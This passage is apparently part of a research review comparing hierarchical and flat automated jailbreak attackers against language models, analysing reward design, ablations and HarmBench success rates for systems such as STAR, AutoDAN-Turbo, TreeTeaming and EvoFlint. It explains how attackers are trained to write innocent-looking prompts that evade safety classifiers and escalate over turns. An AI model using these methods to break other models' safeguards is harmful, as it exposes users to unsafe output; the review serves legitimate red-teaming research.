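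These agents were flat because no upper level learned which policy to choose, but they still used separate networks. Performance fell when the researchers merged those networks into one. The result is therefore stronger evidence against needing a clever planner than against dividing the work. An attacker built on the same principle would pick a framing at random, keep it for a few messages and pick again. If it found as many failures as a planner did, the planner's choices would be adding little.

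Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusion to the designs and tasks they tested, and later work suggests that exploration does not fully explain why hierarchy helps. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) reports that hierarchical methods also do better in offline learning, where an agent trains on recorded experience without exploring on its own.

They did not test transfer to new tasks either. In *On the benefits of pixel-based hierarchical policies for task generalization* (2024), flat and hierarchical agents both learned to walk at the speeds used in training, but the hierarchical agents did better at other speeds. If this carries over to attackers, a planner might help most against a target or goal it was not trained on.

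*Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023) contains the experiment closest to a language-based planner and executor. An upper policy wrote an instruction every eight steps for a lower policy trained in advance. This hierarchical agent learned both the simpler and the harder tasks, while a flat agent with access to the same data learned only the simpler ones. But hierarchy does not always have this advantage. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* (2023) describes a hierarchical agent as competitive with a strong flat one across eight tasks, with the difference between them varying by task.

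### A director and an actor

In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) prove that the hierarchy in their two-level attacker excludes nothing important. The attacker targets agents that play video games or control simulated robots. It makes small changes to what the agent observes, such as the pixels of a game screen, to make the agent earn as little reward as possible. SA-RL, an earlier flat attacker, learns to choose these changes directly. The two-level attacker has a "director" that learns which way to push the agent's behavior, and an "actor" that calculates the change to the observation that pushes it furthest that way.

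Their theorem states that the best possible director, working with this actor, produces the most damaging attack that the limits allow. This is because the set of behaviors the attacker can force on the agent always has at least one of its most damaging members on its outer edge, so the director only has to choose a direction.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's policy is fixed, so it doesn't learn or adapt during the attack.
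- The attacker knows that policy, which the actor needs for its calculation.
- The change to the observation stays within a set size at every step.
- The actor solves its problem exactly, and the director has found its best policy.

The last condition rarely holds in practice. Sun and colleagues' actor uses an approximate method, and training doesn't guarantee the best director. They say their theorem is about how they formulate the problem, and that SA-RL's formulation is also optimal. In theory, then, both attackers can reach the strongest attack.

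The flat attacker, SA-RL, and the director differ in how much they have to search. In an Atari game, SA-RL chooses a change to an entire image, while the director deals with at most 18 possible actions. After equal numbers of training steps, the director and actor did more damage in all 13 Atari comparisons, and SA-RL often did almost none. On robot tasks, where observations are much smaller, SA-RL did far better than it had on Atari and won one comparison in four.

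| Task | Size of observation | Reward without attack | Under SA-RL (flat) | Under director and actor |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong | Image | 21 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | Image | 46,278 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Ant | 111 numbers | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 numbers | 7,117 | −660 | −356 |

The rewards for the two Atari games are for agents trained with DQN, and lower rewards mean stronger attacks. The director and actor use the agent's policy, while SA-RL treats the agent as a black box, so some of the gap may come from that extra knowledge. The comparison measures lost reward, so it doesn't show whether the stronger attacker exploited different weaknesses.

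No comparable theorem covers attackers that write messages to language models. Sun and colleagues' director can choose any direction because a formula defines them all, whereas a language-model planner is limited to strategies it can generate or retrieve. Its executor also has no formula for the most effective message for a given strategy. A good strategy can therefore fail because of poor wording, and the planner may then drop it.

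### Removing strategy or tactics

If strategy narrows the search, removing it should hurt performance more than removing advice about details. *STRIDE* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language-model agent that did household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away. The agent had no adversarial purpose. It saw general strategies throughout each task and could ask for short tactics when it got stuck. A program chose the strategies by how relevant and successful they had been, with a bonus for those it had seldom used, so that it would not settle on a few early choices.

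The full agent completed 92.7% of tasks. Its success rate fell to 72.9% without strategies and to 89.1% without tactics. The number of actions it needed per task rose from 17.3 to 26.1 without strategies and to 20.8 without tactics.

These figures exaggerate how much more strategy matters than the other component. Hong and colleagues removed each component from an agent that had trained with both, so the drop partly reflects how much the agent had learned to rely on it. An agent trained without either component completed 75.3% of tasks, more than the full agent completed without its strategies.

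A fairer estimate comes from an agent trained with strategies but without tactics or feedback on when to request them. It completed 84.3%, 9.0 points more than the agent trained with neither strategies nor tactics. Tactics and feedback together account for the remaining 8.4 points. Some of the 9.0 points may come from outside help, because a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote and revised the strategies. A flat agent given the same advice in its instructions might have gained as much.

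## Experiments that remove one level of a trained attacker

STRIDE's strategies helped an agent with household tasks, where it faced no opponent. Belaire and colleagues ran a similar ablation on their two-level dialogue attacker (first posted in August 2025, revised in October 2026). The full attacker achieved 75.2% of its goals within five turns, compared with 31.2% for the executor alone. But the executor alone apparently had no information about what it was supposed to make the target do, which weakens the gap as evidence for a strategy level.

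### The conversation as a decision process

Belaire and colleagues treat the conversation as a Markov decision process. The state s is the transcript so far, and the attacker's action a is a complete message. The target replies with v, and the next state is the transcript with both texts added. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

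P(v | s, a) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | s, a, v₁ … vᵢ₋₁).

The target itself doesn't change during the attack, so the attacker can only make a harmful reply more likely by choosing its messages well.

Before each message, the planner reads the transcript and the goal σ and writes a guide g of fewer than 25 tokens. The executor reads the transcript and the guide and writes the message. Both levels use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also the main target.

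The rewards come from Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. R(x) is the probability it gives to "unsafe" for a text x, read in the context of the conversation. After each turn, the planner earns

R(v) − R(a),

the score of the target's response minus the score of the attacker's prompt. The subtraction rewards prompts that look innocent. A blatant prompt that scores 0.7 and draws a response scoring 0.9 earns 0.2, while a milder prompt that scores 0.1 and draws a response scoring 0.6 earns 0.5. Innocent prompts are also harder for a filter to catch.

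The planner has to consider later turns too. A value function, trained alongside it, estimates the total reward that will follow a guide:

Q₁(s, g, σ) = E[R(v) − R(a) + γV₁(s′, σ)].

Here s′ is the next state, V₁ is the average of Q₁ over the guides the planner might write next, and γ is 0.99, so later rewards count slightly less. A guide that earns nothing now but leads to a reward of 0.8 two turns later is worth 0.99² × 0.8, or about 0.78. In the shop example, the casual question about discounts could therefore get credit for the receipt that the assistant issues two messages later.

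### Credit for single words

The executor's reward has a third term:

G = R(v) − R(a) + J(g, a).

J is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the guide and the message. Without it, the executor could ignore the guide and repeat whatever message had worked before. G covers only the current turn, so the executor may still choose a blunt message over one that would help in later turns. Training partly corrects this because the executor drafts several messages and the program usually sends the one that Q₁ rates highest.

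G scores a whole message, but the executor chooses one token at a time. To divide the credit among the tokens, the program masks a token, blanking it out and leaving the rest in place, and recalculates G. The drop in G is that token's credit.

Masking one token at a time fails when two words have the same effect. Suppose the executor writes "Show the bill or receipt" to the shop's assistant, and R measures how likely a text is to reveal the discount code. The reply scores 0.80, the message scores 0.10 and the similarity to the guide is 0.20, so G is 0.90. The program then masks the three most important words, individually and in pairs.

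| Words masked | G | Drop from 0.90 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Show | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| bill | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| receipt | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Show, bill | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Show, receipt | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| bill, receipt | 0.20 | 0.70 |

When words are masked one at a time, "bill" scores 0.05 and "receipt" scores 0.10, although the message depends on having at least one of them. Belaire and colleagues instead average the drop over every mask that includes the word. "Bill" then scores (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.70) / 3, or about 0.27, and "receipt" scores 0.30. "Show" scores 0.05 even though it contributes nothing, because it shares masks with the other two words.

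A 20-token message has 190 pairs, so the program tries only the tokens to which Llama Guard pays most attention. Five tokens make ten pairs. A second value function, V₂, then adds the expected credit of the tokens still to come:

V₂(current token) = r₂ + γ × E[V₂(next token)],

where r₂ is the current token's average drop.

The equations compare every masked message with the reply the target already gave, rather than a new one. The credit therefore reflects how much a word affects Llama Guard's output and the match with the guide. It doesn't show whether the target would have refused without that word.

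This way of assigning credit did better in training than spreading the reward evenly over tokens, favoring the last tokens, or masking only single tokens. A flat attacker could use it too, so a fair test of the planner should give both attackers the same method.

### Five versions of the attacker

In the main ablation, Belaire and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B using goals from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A frozen level stays in the attacker but receives no training.

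| Version | Planner | Executor | Goals broken within five turns |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Full attacker | Trained | Trained | 75.2% |
| High level frozen | Untrained | Trained | 47.0% |
| Low level frozen | Trained | Untrained | 40.7% |
| Low level only | Absent | Trained | 31.2% |
| Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | 2.1% |

Training only the planner of an untrained attacker adds 38.6 percentage points, and training only the executor adds 44.9. Training both adds 73.1, less than the sum of the separate gains, so the levels partly substitute for each other.

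Adding an untrained planner accounts for 15.8 points of the 44-point gap in success between the full attacker and the executor alone, and training that planner accounts for the other 28.2. The 28.2 points are the better estimate of what learning to plan contributes, because both attackers in that comparison have a planner that receives the goal. Even so, the planner may have learned to pass on the goal more clearly rather than to find better strategies.

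These results probably come from a target with no memory, because the full attacker's score of 75.2% matches its score in a setting where the target sees only the latest message. When the target saw the whole conversation, the attacker succeeded on 62.5% of goals within five turns. A target without memory can't detect that a conversation is escalating, but earlier messages can't gradually influence it either, so this is an odd setting for measuring the value of a multi-turn plan.

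The gap remained in longer conversations with full history. Within 30 turns, the full attacker succeeded on 95.0% of HarmBench goals against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 35.0% for the version without guides. Against GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model, the full attacker succeeded on 41.0%, and the best of the competing methods, which included X-Teaming, succeeded on 20.0%. This shows that the attacker also works against a model other than the one it was built on, but the competing methods differ from it in too many ways to isolate the planner's effect.

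### The executor did not know the goal

The planner receives the goal as a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation. The executor's system prompt contains only the guide. In the version without a planner, every guide is blank, so removing the planner removes the goal as well as the strategy and leaves the executor with only a transcript.

An attacker without a goal could break 31.2% of them because of how attempts are scored. An attempt succeeds if Llama Guard flags any of the target's replies within the allowed turns, whether or not the reply does what the goal describes. An executor can therefore learn to provoke unsafe text in general. The full attacker also sometimes strayed from the goal. In one published conversation, the goal concerned self-harm, but the target's second reply was about bullying classmates.

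Guides also contain more than strategy. In the same conversation, the planner's first guide only restated the goal as a request. A guide with the instruction to ask for the staff discount code would help the shop's executor a lot, but a flat attacker would have had that information from the start.

PAIR provides a rough check because it is flat and untrained but knows the goal. In the 2025 version of the results, PAIR beat the trained executor without guides in eight of ten comparisons across four targets, tied one and lost one. On Llama-3.1-8B, it broke 52.5% of HarmBench goals within 30 turns, compared with the executor's 35.0%. PAIR also differs from the executor in other ways, so the 17.5-point gap can't be attributed to knowing the goal alone. Still, because the trained executor usually loses to an untrained attacker, it doesn't represent flat attackers in general well.

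Belaire and colleagues' experiments lack a control that trains the executor with the goal itself in place of every guide. If that attacker also broke about 31% of goals, the planner's strategies would account for most of the gap. If it broke about 70%, the executor would have needed little more than the goal.

### Ten fixed guides

Another version of the attacker restricts the planner to choosing among ten templates. Eight give the executor a persona, and two ask for a follow-up or a clarification. The program fills in the goal and a few topic words. This version still achieved 96.0% of HarmBench goals against Llama-3.1-8B within 30 turns, compared with 95.0% for the version that writes its own guides. The tables give no error ranges, and both scores are close to 100%, which leaves little room for a difference between the versions to show.

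Freely written strategies were therefore unnecessary on that test, but they may help against harder targets. On GPT-4o, the attacker succeeded on 55.0% of goals with written guides, 43.5% with templates, and 12.5% without any guides. Templates thus provided 31 of the 42.5 percentage points gained with written guides.

Even the remaining 11.5 points are hard to interpret. In the revised description, the planner writes each guide from scratch. The 2025 version reports the same two GPT-4o scores but describes the written guides as templates that a language model had edited for grammar and coherence. If the 2025 description is correct, better wording may have produced the gain without any new strategy.

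Belaire and colleagues also varied the number of templates while keeping the same trained executor. Adding templates improved the attacker's performance slightly, while removing them all hurt it severely. The goal may matter more than the choice of persona, because every template includes the goal and a blank guide doesn't. But the executor may also have learned to depend on guides, as STRIDE's agent may have learned to depend on its strategies.

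The choice of topic words also mattered little. The program normally picks the words that its value function rates as most important. Picking them at random made training unstable but gave similar results in the final tests. The templates may have helped more during training. Belaire and colleagues say that guides helped prevent mode collapse, in which a policy keeps producing nearly the same output, and so allowed a higher learning rate. This fits the explanation from robot tasks that hierarchy helps an agent explore, but it doesn't show whether choosing templates at random would have worked as well as learning to choose them.

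### Training effort, judging and variety

It is unclear whether the versions in the ablation had equal training, because Belaire and colleagues don't give a separate budget for each one. The schedule they report for the method is 250 episodes, with 24,000 examples and 120,000 parameter updates in total. The full attacker trains two policies and two value functions, so it would have more trained parts even if every version ran for the same number of episodes. Equal computing time would instead give the executor alone more practice.

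Llama Guard supplies the training reward, and the tests use no separate judge. An attacker can raise its score by finding real failures or by finding harmless replies that Llama Guard wrongly flags, and training rewards both. An untrained attacker such as PAIR hasn't had the same chance to learn Llama Guard's mistakes, and the versions in the ablation may have learned them to different degrees.

Such mistakes inflate the success rate more in long conversations, because a single flagged reply counts as a success. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, it would record a false success in about 5% of five-turn conversations and 26% of 30-turn conversations. Some of the 35.0% that the attacker achieved without guides could have come from such errors. A second judge could check this by rereading the saved conversations.

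The full attacker's prompts were also more varied, scoring 0.92 against 0.55 without guides. However, the score measures the distance between prompts, not the number of failure classes. The planner could also have raised it merely by passing on the goals, because an attacker that receives different goals will write about different subjects, while nothing prompts an attacker without them to change the subject.

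Belaire and colleagues published no comparison of failures by class. Their results don't show which goals the full attacker achieved that the executor alone missed, what caused those failures, or whether fixing the failures one attacker found would also have prevented those the other found. The ablation is good evidence that this attacker needs its planner, but it isn't evidence that the planner found a new kind of failure.

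### A trained choice with the goal held constant

*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that targets reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A small trained network chooses one of 17 ways to rewrite the current prompt, and a separate language model does the rewriting. Every version of the attacker starts with the same request, so removing the choice of method doesn't also remove the goal.

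With equal training budgets, the full attacker reached a success rate of 96%, compared with 74% when it could use only one method and 64% when it chose methods at random. Learning which method to use therefore raised the success rate by 32 points over random choice. Choosing methods at random was less successful than using only one.

In Nachum and colleagues' robot experiments, by contrast, random switching between policies often matched a learned hierarchy. Those policies learned from the experience that switching produced, whereas the language model that rewrites Lin and colleagues' prompts never learns, so a poor random choice only uses up an attempt. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines learned and random choices. Its trained prompt rewriter normally receives strategies that have worked on similar prompts, and with probability 0.3 the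 program adds one from a random pool. This improved prompt variety and success, which suggests that a little randomness can keep an attacker from settling too early while still letting it use what it has learned.

Lin and colleagues provide better evidence for a strategy level than the executor-only test does, but their comparison doesn't include a flat attacker that learns to write. With the same training budget, such an attacker might have learned when to use each method without a separate network to choose. The success rates also don't show whether success on the additional goals came from new weaknesses or from more reliable use of old ones.

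### The same split, trained differently

*Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the information the other way around. Its planner writes general rephrasing strategies without seeing the goal, and its executor receives both a strategy and the goal. Only the planner is trained, using half of HarmBench's standard goals. The reported score is the average success rate of its 100 best strategies on the other half.

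One of the baselines, labeled "RL", uses the same planner and executor as Auto-RT but trains them with plain reinforcement learning, so it is not a flat attacker. Auto-RT adds two things to this baseline. It stops an attempt early, with a penalty, if the strategy repeats earlier ones or the rewritten request has drifted from the goal. It also gives partial credit for strategies that work only on a deliberately weakened copy of the target, so the planner gets some signal before it can break the real target.

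Liu and colleagues then defended each target against the first round of strategies and attacked it again.

| Target | Plain RL: first attack | Plain RL: after defense | Auto-RT: first attack | Auto-RT: after defense |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna 13B | 17.8% | 21.0% | 55.4% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.2% | 3.4% | 48.2% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| R2D2 | 8.6% | 4.3% | 12.5% | 41.8% |

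On Gemma 2 2B, changing how the planner learned raised first-attack success by 42 points, nearly as much as Belaire and colleagues gained by adding a planner. On Llama 3 8B, the same change made almost no difference. The training method can therefore matter about as much as the number of levels, and an experiment that changes both can't separate their effects.

The second attack resembles the repair test, but Liu and colleagues don't describe the defense in enough detail to show whether it covered whole classes of failure or only the wording of the first strategies.

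Some results are also hard to reconcile with a successful repair. Auto-RT broke R2D2, a model specially trained to resist attacks, more than three times as often after the defense as before. With early stopping alone, the attack success rate on Vicuna 13B rose from 22.9% to 54.5%. Either the second search was much better than the first or the defense weakened the target, so the second score does not measure the weaknesses that remained after a repair. Another problem is that Llama Guard 2 both supplied the reward and scored the tests.

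In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Liu and colleagues claim that Auto-RT "expands vulnerability coverage". Their evidence that it keeps finding strategies that work is stronger than their evidence that those strategies exploit different faults.

### What a fair flat attacker would have

A trained attacker with a flat design can have most of what Belaire and colleagues' executor lost when its planner was removed. Feng and colleagues' SEMA is given the goal and earns less reward if its messages drift away from it. The attacker in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy* (2025) is also given the goal and uses a tree search to explore several ways a conversation could continue. Neither needs a second policy to choose a strategy.

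A flat attacker can also learn which turns mattered. The simplest form of Group Relative Policy Optimization gives every turn equal credit for the outcome of the conversation, including any pointless remark between the casual question about discounts and the request for the corrected receipt. *MJ* (2026) describes a method that instead scores each turn separately, for its immediate progress and for what it makes possible later. The value function in Belaire and colleagues' planner does a similar job. When they removed the planner, they may also have removed the attacker's best means of learning over several turns.

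Planning may matter less against targets that give in to one short instruction. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) compares two versions of a trained attacker, one limited to a single message and the other allowed up to three turns. On the hardest tasks, the single-turn version's success rate peaked at 73.1% during training, and the multi-turn version's peaked at 77.4%. Although the single-turn version could write much longer messages, both settled on prompts of about 70 tokens.

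The design of *RedTWIZ* (2025) would suit a cleaner ablation. Its trained planner steers a separate attacker model at every turn, but the attacker model has its own objective, so researchers could switch off the planner without hiding the goal from the model that writes the messages. They could then train that model alone, as a flat attacker, for as many turns as the hierarchical attacker, credit each turn separately, and have a judge not used in training score both. To see whether the planner had reached anything new, they could repair the target against the flat attacker's successful attacks and then rerun the successful attacks of the hierarchical one.

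## Attackers that search over strategies

An attacker that searches over prompts usually improves by changing a message that almost worked. In the shop, if a story about being a cashier scores 3, the search tries a politer cashier, then a cashier with an order number, but every message still comes from someone claiming to be staff. Some designers therefore make the attacker search over strategies. It proposes an approach, tests it in many wordings and then looks for a different one. This should prevent strategy collapse, the drift towards a few approaches that already work.

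Attackers that search over strategies usually succeed more often than their rivals, and several produce more varied strategies. It is much less certain that this variety exposes new classes of failure, because none of the attackers' designers repaired a target against the attacks one attacker found and then tested it on the attacks another found.

### How a strategy library fills up

AutoDAN-Turbo is a hierarchical attacker with a flat library, a single list of strategies that doesn't mark which ones are variations of one another. Liu and colleagues built the library by running the attacker on 50 requests and then making five passes through the 400 requests in HarmBench, with up to 150 attempts per request on each pass. They froze the library and tested the attacker on HarmBench again. Its success rate averaged 57.7% across eight targets, compared with 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming, which uses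 eight preset strategies, and 22.8% for PAIR.

The rivals had the same total number of attempts, but practicing on the test requests favors an attacker that remembers what worked. This advantage was probably small, since success fell by less than 4% on requests from other collections.

Before the summarizing model names a strategy, it receives the names and definitions already in the library and an instruction not to repeat them. This discourages duplicates, but an old approach can still enter under a new name, so the library's size is a poor guide to its variety. With Gemma 7B as the attacker, a library of 73 strategies gave an average success rate of 52.5% on seven targets, while a library of 21 strategies, built by a different attacker, gave 48.9%.

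The program had also missed some useful approaches. When Liu and colleagues added seven strategies from published papers, the success rate with Llama 3 70B as the attacker rose from 88.5% to 93.4% against GPT-4 Turbo, and from 34.3% to 39.4% against Llama 2 7B. The library grew by 13 or 14 entries in the process, so some of the gain may have come from further learning.

Liu and colleagues, who designed STAR, provide more direct evidence of collapse. They grouped 500 strategies from each system by embedding, counting every outlier as its own cluster. AutoDAN-Turbo's strategies formed 84 clusters and STAR's formed 198. However, the largest library that AutoDAN-Turbo had built without human strategies had 73 entries, and Liu and colleagues don't explain how they got 500 strategies from AutoDAN-Turbo. Asking it for that many may have produced near-copies.

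A second comparison avoids this problem because both sides start from STAR. Liu and colleagues ran 100 STAR strategies through GPTFuzzer, a program that rewrites its inputs and keeps the rewrites that succeed. This selection raised the success rate from 77% to 79% on Llama 2 7B and from 83% to 87% on GPT-4 Turbo, but it reduced the number of clusters by about a third, from 67 to 43.

Strategies can also lack variety without a reward for success. When Liu and colleagues only prompted Qwen3-4B, the model inside STAR, for strategies, the average distance between them was 0.16, compared with 0.35 for the 100 strategies that STAR starts from and 0.50 for those it generates. A planner that only prompts a language model for another strategy may therefore get the same one in different words.

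### Strategies as vectors

STAR avoids asking for ideas in text alone. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations, and adding a fixed list, or steering vector, to them changes what the model tends to write. STAR uses these vectors in five steps:

1. A language model writes 100 seed strategies and 100 paraphrases of each.
2. For each seed, the program starts with a random vector and adjusts it until the model, given only a general request for a strategy, becomes likely to write that seed's paraphrases. The model's own parameters stay fixed. One vector has to fit 100 wordings, so it should capture the approach and ignore the phrasing.
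3. Principal component analysis finds the independent directions in which the 100 vectors vary, starting with the direction of greatest variation.
4. The program combines these directions at random to make a new vector.
5. The model writes a new strategy while the program adds the new vector to its activations.

The fourth step uses the formula

v = μ + Σ wᵢcᵢ, with wᵢ drawn from N(0, λᵢ).

Here μ is the average of the seed vectors, cᵢ is the i-th direction, and λᵢ is the variance of the seeds along that direction. Directions along which the seeds differ more therefore get larger weights. Suppose one direction runs from claiming no authority to claiming a lot, and another runs from asking a question to requesting a document. A draw that is high on both might produce an auditor who requests a receipt.

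A separate model turns each strategy into a prompt. Liu and colleagues trained this model with Group Relative Policy Optimization on 500 generated strategies and 150 harmful questions, with Llama 2 7B as the target. The judge gave a score of 0 if the prompt had changed the original request, 1 for a refusal, 2 for a partial answer and 3 for a full one.

They then tested STAR and four competing methods on 100 new questions, using the five most effective strategies or prompts from each. GPTFuzz is the GPTFuzzer program used alone, and RLbreaker trains an agent to choose how to rewrite prompts.

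| Attacker | Success: Llama 2 7B | Success: GPT-4 Turbo | Success: Gemini 3 Pro | Average distance between prompts | Simpson index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| STAR | 77% | 83% | 72% | 0.40 | 0.844 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 45% | 70% | 36% | 0.29 | 0.855 |
| GPTFuzz | 38% | 82% | 68% | 0.38 | 0.848 |
| RLbreaker | 36% | 71% | 46% | 0.34 | 0.840 |
| PAIR | 25% | 31% | 22% | 0.26 | 0.857 |

STAR leads by a wide margin on the model it was trained against, but beats GPTFuzz by only one point on GPT-4 Turbo. Choosing the best five prompts also inflates every method's score. When Liu and colleagues picked prompts at random, 23% of STAR's worked on Llama 2 7B, compared with 14% of AutoDAN-Turbo's.

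The evidence on variety is mixed. STAR's strategies were more varied than AutoDAN-Turbo's on all eight measures, but Liu and colleagues didn't compare them with any other rival's. When they compared the variety of STAR's prompts with those of all four rivals, STAR led on four of the eight measures. It came fourth on the Simpson index, which is higher when prompts are spread evenly over many clusters. PAIR, which has no strategy level, came first.

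Most of STAR's success seems to depend on training the prompt writer. An untrained writer given the same kind of strategies succeeded on 30% of questions against Llama 2 7B, or 41% with examples of successful prompts, compared with 77% after training. Changing the source of the strategies often mattered less. With strategies from GPT-4 Turbo, the trained writer succeeded on 76% of questions against Llama 2 7B, about the same as the 75% with strategies drawn at random from STAR. Across all seven targets, STAR's strategies averaged 75% and GPT-4 Turbo's 64%, but the writer had been trained on STAR's. There is no result for a writer trained on the same questions without any strategies, which would be the natural comparison without a hierarchy.

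### Can recombination reach a new class?

Two known strategies that each fail alone can expose a new fault when combined. Suppose the shop's assistant sends files only to customers with an open complaint. Neither a complaint nor a request for a spreadsheet reveals the discount code on its own. But a customer who complains and then asks for a spreadsheet receives one with the code in a hidden column. The fault is in the export program, so requiring staff to log in wouldn't fix it.

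Combining strategies that already work is less likely to reveal a new kind of failure. An attacker who poses as an auditor and requests a corrected receipt may get the code because the assistant believes the attacker is an auditor or because it copies its instructions into the receipt. If the attack needs both faults, either of the existing fixes stops it. If it needs only one, it belongs to a class the tester already knows.

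STAR could find the spreadsheet attack because it keeps seeds that fail when used alone. AutoDAN-Turbo might never store the complaint or the spreadsheet request, because neither raises the score.

The seeds still limit what STAR can combine. Every vector it draws is the seeds' average plus a mixture of their differences, so every vector stays within the space the seeds span. One hundred vectors can vary around their average in at most 99 independent directions, and STAR keeps 98, so the analysis compresses the seeds very little. Calling these directions "strategy primitives" may therefore overstate what the analysis found. The model may still turn a mixed vector into a description that resembles none of the seeds.

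Liu and colleagues tested smaller sets of seeds. The average distance between the resulting strategies nearly tripled, from 0.18 with 20 seeds to 0.37 with 50 and 0.50 with 100, but success on Llama 2 7B barely changed (76%, 79% and 77%). The extra strategies may have exploited the same faults, or exposed new ones on questions where the attacker could already succeed. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the causes of the failures.

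The six strategies that Liu and colleagues list as newly discovered were absent from their seed set, but at least two resemble earlier attacks. One gives the target a creative role to play, and they themselves name role-play as an approach that other attackers converge on. Another splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, as earlier attacks had done.

### A tree in place of a list

TreeTeaming, which attacks vision-language models (models that take images as well as text), organizes strategies by theme in a tree. The root is the overall goal, the parent nodes are general approaches, and the leaves are strategies specific enough to carry out. In a tree for the shop, "claim to be staff" might be a parent with the cashier and the auditor as leaves, and "request a document" might be another with the receipt and the spreadsheet.

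A planner called the Orchestrator either improves a promising leaf or adds a new one. It improves the most successful leaf that is still eligible, meaning that its success rate is above a threshold and the planner has improved it fewer than twice. The threshold is

τ = max{0.4 × (1 − N/15), 0.1},

where N is the number of strategies so far and 15 is the maximum. With six strategies, a leaf must succeed more than 24% of the time. If no leaf qualifies, the Orchestrator reads the whole tree and adds a strategy under an old parent or a new one. The executor then builds the attack with 11 image tools, and a checker rejects attempts that don't follow the strategy.

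To test the tree, Li and colleagues replaced it with a flat library. The Orchestrator still had to create strategies unlike the existing ones, but it received those as a list without parents. They ran both versions on 500 harmful questions, allowing each version 15 strategies and five attempts per sample.

| Target | Success: tree | Success: flat library | Diversity: tree | Diversity: flat library |
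|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 96.4% | 94.8% | 2.719 | 2.602 |
| Gemma3-27B-IT | 92.0% | 87.8% | 2.731 | 2.608 |
| GPT-4o | 87.6% | 71.8% | 2.705 | 2.538 |

The tree did better in every comparison. The gap of 15.8 percentage points on GPT-4o is large, but the gap on Qwen2.5-VL-32B is only eight questions. Li and colleagues don't report repeated searches, so we can't tell how much either version's results would vary from run to run.

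Both versions have a planner and an executor, so this experiment compares two ways of organizing strategies, not a hierarchical attacker with a flat one. It supports the idea that a planner searches more widely when related strategies are grouped together. If a list includes posing as a cashier and posing as an auditor, the planner might add posing as a regional manager and treat that as new. A tree would group all three under claiming to be staff.

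The diversity score is nearest-neighbor entropy, calculated from the strategies' text, not the images. Its scale is also unclear, because ordinary entropy over 15 strategies can't exceed ln 15, about 2.708, yet two of the tree's scores are higher. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking the two versions than for judging how much more varied one is.

Li and colleagues also tried stronger models in each role and found, as with STAR, that improving the executor helped more than improving the planner. Against Qwen3-VL-235B, using Qwen3-Max as the planner raised success by 4.2 points, and using it as the executor raised success by 8.8. The executor upgrade also helped more against the other three targets.

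Strategies transferred between targets much better than finished attacks. Attacks made for DeepSeek-VL, a weaker model, succeeded on 18.8% of questions against GPT-4o. When the executor built new attacks from the same strategies, success rose to 81.6%, six points below the rate for a full search against GPT-4o. The new attacks were also refined up to five times based on GPT-4o's replies, so some of the gain came from extra feedback. Still, most of the strategies useful against GPT-4o could be found without searching on it.

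The best candidate for a distinct weakness is what Li and colleagues call attention diversion, in which harmless content distracts the target from a harmful request. When they added a conspicuous harmless object to the images used in two older attacks, success against GPT-4o rose from 3.4% to 87.5% for one and from 4.9% to 86.0% for the other. Because the same change greatly improved two different attacks, it may exploit a fault that neither had reached before. But they did not compare it with other edits to the images, so the distraction itself may not have caused the gain. A flat attacker might also have found this weakness.

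They also tested AdaShield, a defense that instructs the target to check an image for harmful content before answering. On GPT-4o, it reduced TreeTeaming's success rate from 87.6% to 75.4%, and that of MML, an attack built on a single image trick, from 97.8% to 53.6%. A varied set of strategies should resist one defense better than a single trick does. But they didn't test the flat library against AdaShield, so the result doesn't show that the tree helped.

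### Evolving conversation plans

EvoFlint applies a similar search to long conversations. Each strategy is a plan with several phases, each with an aim and a maximum number of turns. A plan for the shop might allow up to two turns for the complaint, three for questions about discounts and one for the receipt. The executor chooses the words and adapts the plan to the goal, which might be to get an address instead of the discount code.

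The program makes new plans in four ways. It revises a plan after reading the conversations where that plan failed, varies a plan freely, combines phases from two plans, or invents a plan from scratch. After each round, another model writes down lessons about the target to inform later plans.

Qiao and colleagues give each plan two fitness scores. The first is the share of trial conversations that end in a violation, and the second is the highest severity of any reply in those trials. One plan outranks another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one.

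| Plan | Share of trials with a violation | Highest severity |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In this invented example, neither A nor B outranks the other, so the search can keep both. C and D both failed, but C outranks D because it got a partial answer. The complaint in the spreadsheet attack could survive this way until the program combined it with a request for a file.

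The archive has a section for each of six risk categories, and each section holds up to 15 plans. To enter, a plan has to do well on a combination of its novelty, measured as its average embedding distance from its nearest neighbors, and its fitness relative to those neighbors. An unusual plan can therefore get in with a lower success rate than a near-copy, which has to outperform the plans it resembles.

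Qiao and colleagues tested EvoFlint on 159 HarmBench behaviors. The strongest of its six rivals was X-Teaming, which plans afresh for every goal.

| Target | EvoFlint | X-Teaming |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.3% | 76.1% |
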